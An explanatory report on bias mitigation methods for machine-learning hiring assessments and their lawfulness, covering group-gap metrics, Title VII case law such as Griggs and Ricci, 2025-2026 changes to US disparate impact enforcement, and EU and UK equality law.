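# Which bias mitigation methods for machine-learning hiring assessments are lawful in the US and Europe, stage by stage

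## What are bias mitigation methods, and when are they applied?

Bias mitigation methods are techniques for reducing the differences between demographic groups in a machine-learning model's output. They change the data used to build the model, the procedure that builds it, or the scores it produces. Computer scientists devised most of them for prediction problems in general, but employers can apply them to assessment models, which use data about past applicants or employees to score new applicants. An employer may find that such a model passes women less often than men, or Black applicants less often than white ones, and may want to narrow the gap, partly to lower the risk of a lawsuit and partly to hire a more diverse workforce. Whether a method is lawful depends largely on how it works, especially on whether it needs the applicant's race or sex during scoring.

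### How an employer builds and uses an assessment model

Résumé screeners are a common kind of assessment model. In *Bias Mitigation Methods*, Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) describe one that uses logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a person and turns the total into a probability. The developer collects the applications of past hires, including their qualifications, education and years of experience, and an algorithm sets the weights so that the formula matches past outcomes as closely as possible. The formula then classifies each new applicant as "likely fit" or "not", and the company interviews the likely fits. A recruiter should review the result, but people tend to accept a machine's output, and when they do, the classification decides who gets an interview.

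In an automatically scored interview, the applicant records answers to questions, software transcribes the speech, and a second program converts the transcript into numbers. The assessment model, trained on human ratings of earlier interviews, then uses those numbers to predict the rating a human interviewer would have given. The numbers are called predictors, and the outcome the model predicts is called the ground truth. Here the ground truth is the human rating, but in other assessments it is past hiring decisions or job performance.

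*Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (Hickman, Huynh and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, divides this work into four stages: generating the training data, training the model, testing it and deploying it. Developers often return to an earlier stage, for instance to collect more data after poor test results.

Bias can enter while the developer is still assembling data. If most of the past applicants are men, and the link between predictors and outcome differs by sex, the model will fit men better. Amazon dropped a hiring model that was trained on male-dominated hiring data and marked down résumés with terms like "women's chess club," according to *Invisible Filters* (2025). In interviews, transcription software makes more errors with Black speakers and with people who have accents, and an interviewer's rating may reflect an applicant's looks or accent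 as well as the answers. Hickman and colleagues cite work showing that the adverse impact of a model's predictions rises linearly with the gap between groups in the ground truth.

Training a model means choosing the weights that minimise a loss function, which measures the model's total error. Ordinary least squares regression, for example, minimises the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted outcomes. That sum does not account for group membership, so a developer who looks only at accuracy may choose a model with a wide gap between groups when another model is nearly as accurate and has a narrow gap.

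At the testing stage, the developer scores people whose data were not used in training, then checks the gaps between groups and the validity of the scores, meaning how well they measure or predict what they should. The best test sample is collected after the training data, since it resembles real use. The gap in a sample of current employees can differ from the gap among applicants. Pooling several jobs can hide a gap if the model favours men for one job and women for another.

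Deployment begins when the employer uses the scores to make decisions about real applicants, either by setting a cut-off or by ranking them. The model can become outdated during this stage. For example, if applicants start writing their answers with a large language model, a polished answer may no longer indicate the same things about them. For older scoring systems based on biographical questionnaires, researchers recommended rechecking validity every two to three years.

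### Measuring a group gap

The adverse impact ratio is the lower of two groups' selection rates divided by the higher. It is useful with or without the four-fifths rule, which comes from the US Uniform Guidelines of 1978 and counts a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. On 8 December 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, voted 2-1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*.

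The standardised group difference, d, describes the scores themselves, before anyone sets a cut-off. It is the difference between the two groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread within a group:

d = (mean of A − mean of B) / standard deviation

Suppose 600 people from group A and 400 from group B apply for a job. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and B's mean is 0.5 lower (d = 0.5). The employer sets the cut-off 0.5 above A's mean, which is 1.0 above B's. Then 30.9% of A and 15.9% of B pass, or about 185 and 63 people, and the ratio of B's pass rate to A's is 0.51. For the ratio to reach 0.8 at the same cut-off, about 99 people from group B would have to pass, 36 more than do, or d would have to fall to about 0.18.

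The ratio depends heavily on where the employer puts the cut-off, even though d stays at 0.5 throughout:

| Cut-off, relative to A's mean | A passing | B passing | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 below | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.82 |
| At the mean | 50.0% | 30.9% | 0.62 |
| 0.5 above | 30.9% | 15.9% | 0.51 |
| 1.0 above | 15.9% | 6.7% | 0.42 |

The same model can satisfy the four-fifths rule when an employer rejects few applicants but fail it badly when the employer is selective.

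The ratio is also unstable when few people apply. In an example from Waller and colleagues, ten men and ten women apply and the screener picks four men and two women, a ratio of 0.5. Picking one more woman would raise it to 0.75. In the pool of 1,000, one more success for group B moves the ratio by less than 0.01. Statisticians therefore also check whether chance could explain a gap. A standard comparison of two proportions puts the gap in the large pool at more than five standard errors, which chance almost never produces. The gap among the 20 applicants is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

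Computer scientists often call the ratio "disparate impact", a term US lawyers use for a theory of liability. Some also divide the higher rate by the lower, as in the formula in an earlier survey, *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023). With that formula, the running example scores 1.94 and the four-fifths threshold becomes 1.25.

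### Why a gap is not proof of error

Many computer science papers use "bias" to mean any difference in group means. Psychologists who design tests use it to mean error. A test has measurement bias if it gives one group systematically wrong scores, and predictive bias if it systematically over- or under-predicts that group's later performance. Professional testing standards in the US reject the idea that fairness means equal group results, because groups in an applicant pool may really differ in average qualifications. The standards do treat a gap in results as a reason to look harder for error.

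An approximate formula for predictive bias, which Hickman and colleagues take from earlier work, shows how to look:

predictive bias ≈ d(performance) − r × d(score)

Here r is the correlation between score and job performance, and r × d(score) is the performance gap that the scores predict. If r = 0.4 in the running example, the scores predict a performance gap of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If groups A and B differ by 0.2 on the job, the result is zero and the scores are unbiased predictors. If the score gap is still 0.5 but the groups perform equally well, the result is −0.2 and the scores underrate group B.

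A mitigation method's effect on accuracy depends on whether the original scores were biased. If they underrated group B, narrowing the gap corrects an error. If they were unbiased, narrowing d to 0.18 with r unchanged makes the model overrate group B by 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.18 ≈ 0.13 standard deviations. Hickman and colleagues expect most organisations to accept this, since the law restricts adverse impact but barely addresses predictive bias.

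There are two serious objections to relying on this test. First, job performance is often measured by supervisor ratings, and if supervisors underrate group B too, the test will not detect the model's bias. Second, some argue that even an accurate model can be unfair, because unequal schooling and other past disadvantages produced the difference in qualifications. Psychologists long held that predictive bias is rare in hiring tests, though more recent research disputes this.

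### Three families of methods

Hickman and colleagues gathered bias mitigation methods from several disciplines. They searched five databases covering psychology, business, engineering and computer science, using terms such as "algorithmic fairness" and "bias mitigation", and found 3,321 records. After removing duplicates and other unsuitable records, they screened 1,195 titles and abstracts and obtained 373 of the 382 articles they sought. They dropped 51 that neither defined a fairness measure nor described a mitigation method, and added six by following citations, which left 328. The lead author coded every article, and two co-authors each coded about half.

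The articles contain 264 mentions of pre-processing methods, 256 of in-processing and 92 of post-processing, and one article can contribute several mentions. These counts show where researchers have put their effort, but not which methods work in hiring, because the review included studies from many fields. The 2023 survey by Waller and colleagues suggests that few methods have been tried on employment data. Of the 33 methods it covers, 32 had been tried on a 1994 US census dataset and only two on the one employment dataset in the list, which covers 118 people.

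Pre-processing methods change the training data before the model is trained. A developer can collect more data from an under-represented group, duplicate its records (oversampling), discard some of the larger group's records (undersampling), or give some records more weight than others (reweighing). The developer can also drop predictors with large group differences, or transform them until the groups look alike. The ground truth can be changed too, for instance by oversampling high-rated members of the group with the lower average rating until the two groups' averages match.

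In-processing takes place during training, and most versions add a second term to the loss function. In a simple form, the algorithm minimises

average squared error + λ × (mean score of A − mean score of B)²

where λ is a number that the developer chooses. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. As λ rises, the algorithm gives up some accuracy for a smaller gap. A less common approach trains a separate model for each group.

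Post-processing changes a trained model's output without changing the model. Thresholding sets a different cut-off for each group. Reject option classification changes decisions only for people close to the cut-off, where the model is least certain. It turns some rejections in the disadvantaged group into acceptances and some acceptances in the advantaged group into rejections. Hickman and colleagues assign these methods to the testing stage, because developers add them after a first test reveals a gap. Deployment has hardly any methods of its own except score banding, in which an employer treats all scores within a certain range as equal.

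Waller and colleagues (2024) use the same three families but distinguish them by what a developer needs access to. Pre-processing requires the training data and works with any type of model. In-processing requires the model itself, and many versions suit only one type, such as decision trees. Post-processing usually requires only the outputs, which makes it the easiest option for an employer that buys a vendor's closed product. They also note a subgroup, intra-processing, which adjusts outputs but requires some knowledge of the model's internals. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), a study of software fairness, keeps the three families and adds ensemble methods, which combine several models or several stages of mitigation.

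### Does the method need the applicant's group at scoring time?

An employer cannot tell whether a method is lawful from its stage alone, because each stage includes both group-specific and group-agnostic methods. A group-specific method requires the applicant's protected characteristic when the applicant is scored. A group-agnostic method scores every applicant by the same rule, even if the developer used group data to create that rule.

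| Family | Group-agnostic | Group-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Oversampling, undersampling, reweighing, dropping predictors | Transforming an applicant's predictors according to group |
| In-processing | Gap penalty in the loss function | Separate model for each group, or group as a predictor |
| Post-processing | Same transformation for every score | Separate cut-offs, reject option classification |

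Reweighing requires the developer to know the race or sex of the people in the training data, but the model doesn't use a new applicant's race or sex, so two applicants with identical résumés get identical scores. With separate cut-offs, those two applicants may get different results if they belong to different groups. If the employer in the running example lowers group B's cut-off by 0.5, 30.9% of each group passes, but an applicant who scores 0.2 above A's mean now passes if they are in B and fails if they are in A.

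Group-agnostic post-processing, which adjusts scores without using group membership, does little to reduce adverse impact. Applying the same increasing transformation to everyone's scores leaves their ranking unchanged, so an employer with 248 places would select the same 248 people as before. Post-processing therefore reliably reduces adverse impact only when it uses group membership.

US law forbids disparate treatment (treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic) and subgroup norming (adjusting test scores or cut-offs by group). EU and UK law forbid direct discrimination, the nearest European counterpart of disparate treatment. Hickman and colleagues therefore consider it unlawful in the US and Europe to use group-specific methods in a deployed hiring model, but acceptable to use group data while developing the model. A model that scores applicants without using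 group membership can still produce adverse impact, which may be unlawful as disparate impact in the US or indirect discrimination in Europe.

Waller and colleagues are more cautious about bias mitigation during development. In their view, any method that uses protected characteristics risks unlawfully favoring the disadvantaged group, though post-processing carries the most risk. A reweighed résumé screener could therefore still be unlawful, even though it does not use race or sex when it scores applicants, because its developer chose the weights with group membership in mind.

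## How does US law treat unequal treatment and unequal results?

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US statute on discrimination in hiring. It covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and it applies to governments and to private employers with at least 15 employees. Separate statutes cover age and disability. A rejected applicant can sue under Title VII for disparate treatment (unequal treatment) or disparate impact (unequal results). An employer that mitigates bias by altering a model to help one group lowers the risk of a disparate impact claim from that group, but may give members of another group a disparate treatment claim.

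### Disparate treatment

Under section 703(a)(1), an employer may not refuse to hire an individual "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". The applicant must prove intent, but this means only that the employer acted on the characteristic, so a good motive is no defense. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs involving lead to protect any children they might conceive. The Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination.

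An accurate group average does not justify unequal treatment either. Los Angeles's water and power department made female employees pay almost 15% more into the pension fund than men because women live longer on average. Nobody disputed that average, but in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) the Court found a violation, because Title VII protects individuals and many women die younger than the average man. The same reasoning applies to an assessment model that uses sex as a predictor. Even if the weight on sex is correct for women as a group, a woman would get a different score from a man with identical answers.

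Since 1991, section 703(m) of Title VII has allowed an applicant to win by showing that race or sex was "a motivating factor" in the decision, even if there were other reasons. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway escapes damages and an order to hire, but a court can still declare the practice unlawful and order the employer to stop. White and male applicants have the same protection as anyone else, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) after a lower court had demanded extra evidence from a heterosexual woman. Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs that require a particular sex, religion or national origin, but no such exception for race.

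### Disparate impact, from *Griggs* to section 703(k)

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company's power station in Draper, North Carolina, had hired Black workers only into its labour department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company added two aptitude tests to the high school diploma it required of new hires in the better-paid departments. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two used at Duke Power, an adverse impact ratio of about 0.1.

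The lower courts found that the company had no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this did not matter. White employees who had neither the diploma nor the test scores were doing their jobs well, so the company could not show that its requirements were related to job performance. The company relied on section 703(h), which permits professionally developed ability tests, but the Court read it to cover only job-related tests. Later decisions traced disparate impact to section 703(a)(2), which bars employers from classifying people in ways that "deprive or tend to deprive" them of opportunities because of a protected characteristic.

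The Supreme Court made disparate impact claims harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). It required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that caused a gap and to prove that the employer's justification was inadequate. Congress reversed the ruling on justification in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which added disparate impact to Title VII as section 703(k). A claim now has three steps: impact, business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives.

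In an impact claim, the applicant must prove that "a particular employment practice" causes the gap. If the parts of a selection process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the applicant may challenge the whole process as one practice. A complex assessment model seems a natural candidate, since its predictors interact and it may be impossible to tell which of them produced the gap. Courts often look for a difference of more than two or three standard errors, and the gap in the running example is more than five.

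The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". For a model, the usual evidence is a correlation between its scores and job performance, and this evidence is only as good as the performance measure. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a North Carolina paper mill defended its tests with a study that compared test scores with supervisors' rankings of their workers. The Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had based their rankings on. A model trained on interviewers' or managers' ratings may have the same weakness.

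If the employer proves business necessity, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice that has less disparate impact and serves its needs. A retrained version of the same model could be such an alternative. Under section 703(k)(2), an employer cannot use business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination.

### A balanced result does not excuse a biased step

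Under *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employer cannot defend a biased screener by making up for it later, for instance by favouring group B among the people who get interviews. Connecticut required employees who wanted to become permanent welfare eligibility supervisors to pass a written exam. Of 259 white candidates, 206 passed (79.5%), and of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54.2%), so the Black pass rate was 0.68 times the white pass rate. The state then promoted 35 white candidates (13.5% of all white candidates) and 11 Black candidates (22.9% of all Black candidates). Four Black employees who had held the post provisionally sued after failing the exam. The state replied that its final result favoured Black candidates.

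The Court ruled against the state by five votes to four. Justice Brennan reasoned that Title VII gives each person the right to compete without barriers unrelated to the job, and that promoting one Black employee does not help another whom the exam excluded. In dissent, Justice Powell objected that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so a court should not ignore the group's overall result. He feared that employers would drop their tests or turn to quotas.

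Suppose the employer in the running example, whose screener passes 185 people from A and 63 from B, then hires 12 from A and 8 from B, which is 2% of each group. The 337 people from B whom the screener rejected can still challenge the screener. And if interviewers equalized the hiring rates by preferring members of B, the 173 people from A who passed the screener but got no offer may have a disparate treatment claim.

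### Preferences for a disadvantaged group

Section 703(j) addresses an objection raised by opponents of Title VII in 1964, that it would force employers to hire by quota. Under this section, Title VII does not require an employer to give any group preferential treatment because the group's share of the employer's workforce is smaller than its share of the population or of the available workers.

The Supreme Court has allowed employers to adopt some preferences voluntarily. At a Kaiser Aluminum plant in Louisiana, 5 of 273 skilled craftworkers were Black, while 39% of the local workforce was Black. Kaiser and the union reserved half the places in a training programme for Black employees until the two shares matched. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Court upheld the plan. It reasoned that section 703(j) says only that the law does not "require" preferences, and that Congress could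 have written "require or permit" if it had meant to ban them. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Court let a California county agency count sex as one factor in promoting a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75. Women held none of the agency's 238 skilled craft positions. Both plans were temporary, addressed marked imbalances in traditionally segregated jobs and left opportunities for other workers.

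Neither case helps much with an assessment model. The plans openly gave a limited preference in jobs with a history of exclusion, whereas bias mitigation usually responds to a gap in test data. Both cases also predate the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores by group.

### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

The Court's fullest treatment of the conflict between the two theories is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The union contract made the written exam 60% of the score and the oral exam 40%. The city paid a consulting firm $100,000 to develop the exams. The consultants interviewed and observed serving officers, surveyed them about their work, and deliberately over-represented minority firefighters in this research so that the questions would not favour white candidates. Two-thirds of the oral examiners were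 members of minorities. The results still showed large gaps:

| Exam | Group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | n/a |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.54 |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0.34 |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | n/a |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |

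City rules limited each promotion to the top three scorers. Ten people, all white, were eligible for the eight open lieutenant posts. Nine people, seven white and two Hispanic, were eligible for the seven open captain posts. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. After five public meetings, the civil service board split 2-2 on whether to certify the results, so the city promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, all of whom had passed, sued for disparate treatment.

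The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy reasoned that the city had rejected the results because of the race of the successful candidates, which was disparate treatment unless the city had a valid defence. The city's defence was that it had acted to avoid disparate impact liability. It argued that a good-faith belief that it would be liable should be enough, but the Court thought this would encourage employers to discard results at the first sign of a gap, and so lead to quotas in practice. The firefighters wanted the city to prove that it would have been liable, which the Court thought would discourage employers from correcting their own mistakes. The Court adopted an intermediate standard from its constitutional cases, under which an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it will face disparate impact liability if it does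 not take the race-conscious action.

The gaps alone did not meet that standard, although every ratio was far below 0.8. They were enough only for the opening step of a disparate impact claim. The city would have been liable only if the exams were unrelated to the job, or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact. The consultants' research supported the exams, and city officials had not asked for the technical report that would have documented their validity. One proposed alternative was to weight the written exam 30% and the oral exam 70%, but the city had no evidence that this would identify good officers equally well. A rival consultant's remarks about other kinds of assessment were too brief and inconsistent to be strong evidence.

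The Court then distinguished what New Haven had done from designing a fair test. Title VII, Kennedy wrote, does not stop an employer from considering, before giving a test, how to design it to provide "a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". The employer may also invite comments on fairness at that stage. But once it has set up the process and told candidates the criteria, it may not throw out the results, because candidates by then legitimately expect that race will not decide the outcome. The New Haven candidates had also spent months studying, some at considerable expense. A developer who compares several models before anyone applies is closer to the test designer, while an employer that scores applicants and then discards the scores is closer to New Haven. The majority did not say how far a designer may go to achieve a particular racial result, and computer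 scientists and lawyers now disagree about it.

Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that an employer with good cause to doubt its test should be free to abandon it, and that New Haven had such cause because other cities gave much less weight to written exams. She doubted that the "strong basis" standard would leave employers much room. The city, which had been sued for discarding the results, was then sued for using them. Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter who had done very well on the oral exam, challenged the 60/40 weighting, and in 2011 a federal appeals court let his disparate impact claim go ahead.

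### The Uniform Guidelines

Most employers have long judged their legal risk by the Uniform Guidelines. The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice jointly adopted them in August 1978 to give the federal government one position on selection procedures. Under the guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it.

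The agencies use the four-fifths rule as a working threshold for adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. The agencies also said they would generally not pursue an employer over one component of a hiring process when the whole process had no adverse impact. After *Teal*, this policy limited only the agencies' own enforcement and did not protect employers from private lawsuits.

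An employer can validate a procedure in three ways. A criterion-related study shows that scores predict or correlate with important parts of the work. A content study shows that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait that matters for the job. Most machine-learning assessments depend on criterion-related evidence because developers build them from correlations. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) counts 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study.

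Congress never gave the EEOC power to make binding rules on what counts as discrimination under Title VII. Courts may therefore depart from the guidelines, though many have treated them as persuasive. Four justices remarked in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that the four-fifths rule had been only a rule of thumb for courts.

### The Justice Department's three corrections

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 set a policy of eliminating the use of disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing such liability and required the Attorney General and the EEOC chair to review pending cases that relied on it. In September 2025 the EEOC told its field offices to close pending disparate impact charges. In February 2026 EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the commission's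 approach was constitutional, and the office replied on 9 June that it was unconstitutional. The Justice Department presented the opinion as a step in carrying out the order.

The Office of Legal Counsel starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which bars the government from discriminating by race and from inducing others to do so. The office argues that nearly every hiring criterion has some disparate impact on some group, so an employer that fears liability will monitor its hiring results by race and change its practices to improve them. The office treats even a neutral change made for that purpose as discrimination. On this view, a broad version of disparate impact would mean the government was pushing employers to discriminate. To avoid finding the statute unconstitutional, the office reads it narrowly, as a way to detect hidden intent. It relies on Justice Scalia's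 separate opinion in *Ricci*, on the limits the Supreme Court placed on disparate impact in a 2015 housing case, and on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court narrowed a results-based rule in the Voting Rights Act.

Three corrections follow, one for each step of a claim:

| Step | Who must prove it | Uniform Guidelines and earlier practice | Office of Legal Counsel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Applicant | A practice has adverse impact; a ratio below 0.8 is generally enough for the agencies | The practice itself, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the gap |
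| Business necessity | Employer | Usually a validation study | Any rational, convenient or helpful link to a valid business purpose; tests are presumptively job-related |
| Alternative | Applicant | Less impact with substantially equal validity | Less impact and equal effectiveness, including on cost; a debatable case fails |

The largest change is to business necessity. Under the guidelines, an employer using a résumé model with a ratio of 0.51 would need a validation study. Under the opinion, it would probably need only a plausible reason to think that the model's predictors relate to the job, though the opinion does not discuss machine learning. The change to alternatives also affects mitigation. Suppose retraining narrows d from 0.5 to 0.3, which raises the ratio at the same cut-off from 0.51 to 0.69, while the model's correlation with performance falls from 0.40 to 0.39. An applicant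 could argue that the two models are substantially equal in validity, but under the opinion the employer could refuse the retrained one because it is slightly less accurate.

Under the opinion, statistics can still serve as evidence of intentional discrimination, especially in a case about a pattern or practice. The opinion does not cover age, since the Constitution gives age much weaker protection than race. The office also rejects the view that only minorities can bring disparate impact claims, so a white or male applicant could bring such a claim over a model that favours others.

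### The former officials' reply

On 1 July Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, both former EEOC chairs, joined other former officials in a public reply to the opinion. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, summarises the reply. The former officials argue that Title VII was never only about motive, since the 1964 text already covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They note that no other justice joined Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, and that the majority in that case resolved the conflict without narrowing disparate impact. They add that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts, which differs greatly from an employer's choice of test.

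The former officials have the stronger argument about what the statute means. Whatever the 1964 text covered, Congress added an explicit disparate impact provision in 1991 that does not require intent. One stated purpose of the 1991 act was to codify "business necessity" and "job related" as the Court had used those terms in *Griggs* and other cases before *Wards Cove*. The office's test looks easier for employers than even the one in *Wards Cove*, where the Court said that an insubstantial justification was not enough, because employers could then discriminate through seemingly neutral practices. The office's position on alternatives is stronger. Section 703(k) refers courts to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, but the plurality in *Watson* had already said a year earlier that the cost and other burdens of alternatives were relevant.

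The constitutional dispute is harder to settle, and it depends on how employers respond to the fear of liability. Disparate impact law may encourage discrimination if they adjust results until group differences look acceptable, but not if they check that their tests relate to the job. The former officials say that the office identified no evidence of such pressure. *Ricci* is at least one example, since New Haven discarded its test results and said it did so out of fear of liability. But *Ricci* also made that response unlawful without strong evidence that the employer would otherwise be liable, which should weaken the incentive. The Court left the constitutional question open in *Ricci*, and its current majority may be receptive to the office's view.

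Burrows has since made the argument about hiring software herself. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she calls traditional civil rights law one of the few existing tools for holding employers accountable for automated systems, because it forces them to show that a screening device measures what the job requires. An AI screener may reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain, which is a strong practical argument against a presumption of job-relatedness. Anyone can see how a typing test relates to a job, but the connection between a job and a model with thousands of predictors may be visible only in a validation study.

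### What the agencies have withdrawn

The EEOC first voted, on 29 June 2026, to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action and the related section of its compliance manual. The rescission took effect on 6 July, and the commission did not ask for public comment because it classed the rescission as an interpretive rule, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association.

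Before the EEOC rescinded them, the guidelines let an employer analyse its own practices and, if it found actual or potential adverse impact, take "reasonable action", which could include goals and timetables that took account of race or sex. This was the closest thing to official permission for race-conscious mitigation. The guidelines also gave employers a defence, because section 713(b) of Title VII protects an employer from liability for relying in good faith on a written EEOC interpretation, even if the EEOC later withdraws it. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), another note to clients, advises employers to review any programme that gives an advantage based on a protected characteristic, since reliance on the guidelines no longer protects new decisions. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later rulings have undercut *Weber* and *Johnson*, but both are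 still binding because only the Supreme Court can overrule them.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the rules for federal hiring, then issued an interim final rule deleting references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations, citing the June opinion. The rule took effect on 31 July. NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures. The rule changes little for private employers.

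The status of the Uniform Guidelines is less certain. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Lucas said at the EEOC's July meeting that a proposal on the issues in the June opinion was under consideration. The National Law Review found two rescissions on the EEOC's regulatory agenda. The agenda projected final action in November 2026 on the one covering the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had submitted a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines for White House review.

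TrustList, a British website, reported the 2-1 vote on 8 December to rescind the selection standards. The report fits the agenda, but it is thin evidence for a change this large. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) covers a different 2-1 vote at that day's meeting, which ended large companies' annual reports on the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers. It does not mention the guidelines. Until the EEOC publishes a final rule, the rescission remains reported but unconfirmed, and January 2027 is a projected date. According to the EEOC's summary of the plan, other agencies could still apply the guidelines after a rescission.

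### Whom the opinion binds, and who can still sue

The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch, and federal agencies have long treated its opinions as controlling. It was once less clear whether the EEOC had to follow them, because Congress set it up as a commission with some independence from the president. An executive order of February 2025 required independent agencies to follow the legal interpretations of the president and the Attorney General, and Lucas both asked for this opinion and welcomed it. Federal enforcement staff will therefore follow it. Judges are not bound by it, and neither the opinion nor an executive order can amend a statute. As Husch Blackwell points out, section 703(k) and the Supreme Court's decisions remain the controlling law, and state and local agencies can enforce their own statutes.

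An applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, usually within 180 days, or 300 days where a state or local agency also handles discrimination complaints. The EEOC cannot block the lawsuit by declining to pursue the charge. If it dismisses the charge, it issues a notice, and the applicant then has 90 days to sue. The judge applies the statute and precedent, and the employer cannot defeat the claim merely by pointing to the June opinion.

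The loss of federal enforcement still matters because few rejected applicants can tell how a model scored other people. The EEOC could use its subpoena power and workforce data to find patterns. Lucas says that it can still subpoena demographic data in its investigations, but Karla Gilbride, the agency's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that enforcement would become slower and less efficient without the annual reports. Private lawyers must find the patterns themselves, and they have less to gain from disparate impact cases. A disparate impact plaintiff can win back pay, a change in the practice and legal fees, but not compensatory or punitive damages, which are available only for intentional discrimination. Those damages are capped at between $50,000 and $300,000 per person, depending on the employer's size, though section 1981, a separate statute, allows uncapped claims in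 race cases. An employer considering a mitigation method in December 2026 faces a federal government that has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact and is actively looking for disparate treatment, while private plaintiffs can still bring either claim.

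## What do EU and UK equality law allow?

European law also distinguishes unequal treatment from unequal results, but it gives employers slightly more room than US law to favour a disadvantaged group when they score applicants. Three EU directives, which oblige each member state to pass matching national laws, cover discrimination in hiring: Directive 2000/43 on race and ethnic origin, Directive 2000/78 on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and Directive 2006/54 on sex. A rejected applicant sues under national law, and national courts can ask the European Court of Justice what a directive means. After leaving the EU, the UK kept the *Equality Act 2010*, which implemented the directives in England, Wales and Scotland. British tribunals still follow rulings that the European Court made before the end of 2020, but later ones do not bind them.

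### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination occurs when an employer treats one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation "on grounds of" race, sex or another protected characteristic, or "because of" it in section 13 of the UK Act. Neither a good motive nor an accurate group average is a defence. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the European Court ruled that insurers could not charge men and women different premiums, even though sex predicts life expectancy. The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about pensions in *Manhart*. A résumé model that adds points for being a woman would be open to the same objection. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of adjustment to a mechanical thumb that pushes up one group's scores.

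The exceptions are narrow, as Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*. An employer may require a characteristic that the job genuinely demands, such as being a woman to play a female film role. It may also take lawful positive action. Age is a special case because both EU and UK law let an employer justify direct age discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and acts proportionately.

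Indirect discrimination occurs when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" puts a group at a "particular disadvantage". An employer has a general defence to indirect discrimination if it can show that it has a legitimate aim and that its means are "appropriate and necessary". The European Court of Justice developed this defence in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), where a German department store had excluded part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. The store had to prove that the exclusion was necessary to meet a real business need. Hiring capable people is a legitimate aim, so a dispute over an assessment model would depend on whether the model identifies them and whether a less harmful tool would do so equally well.

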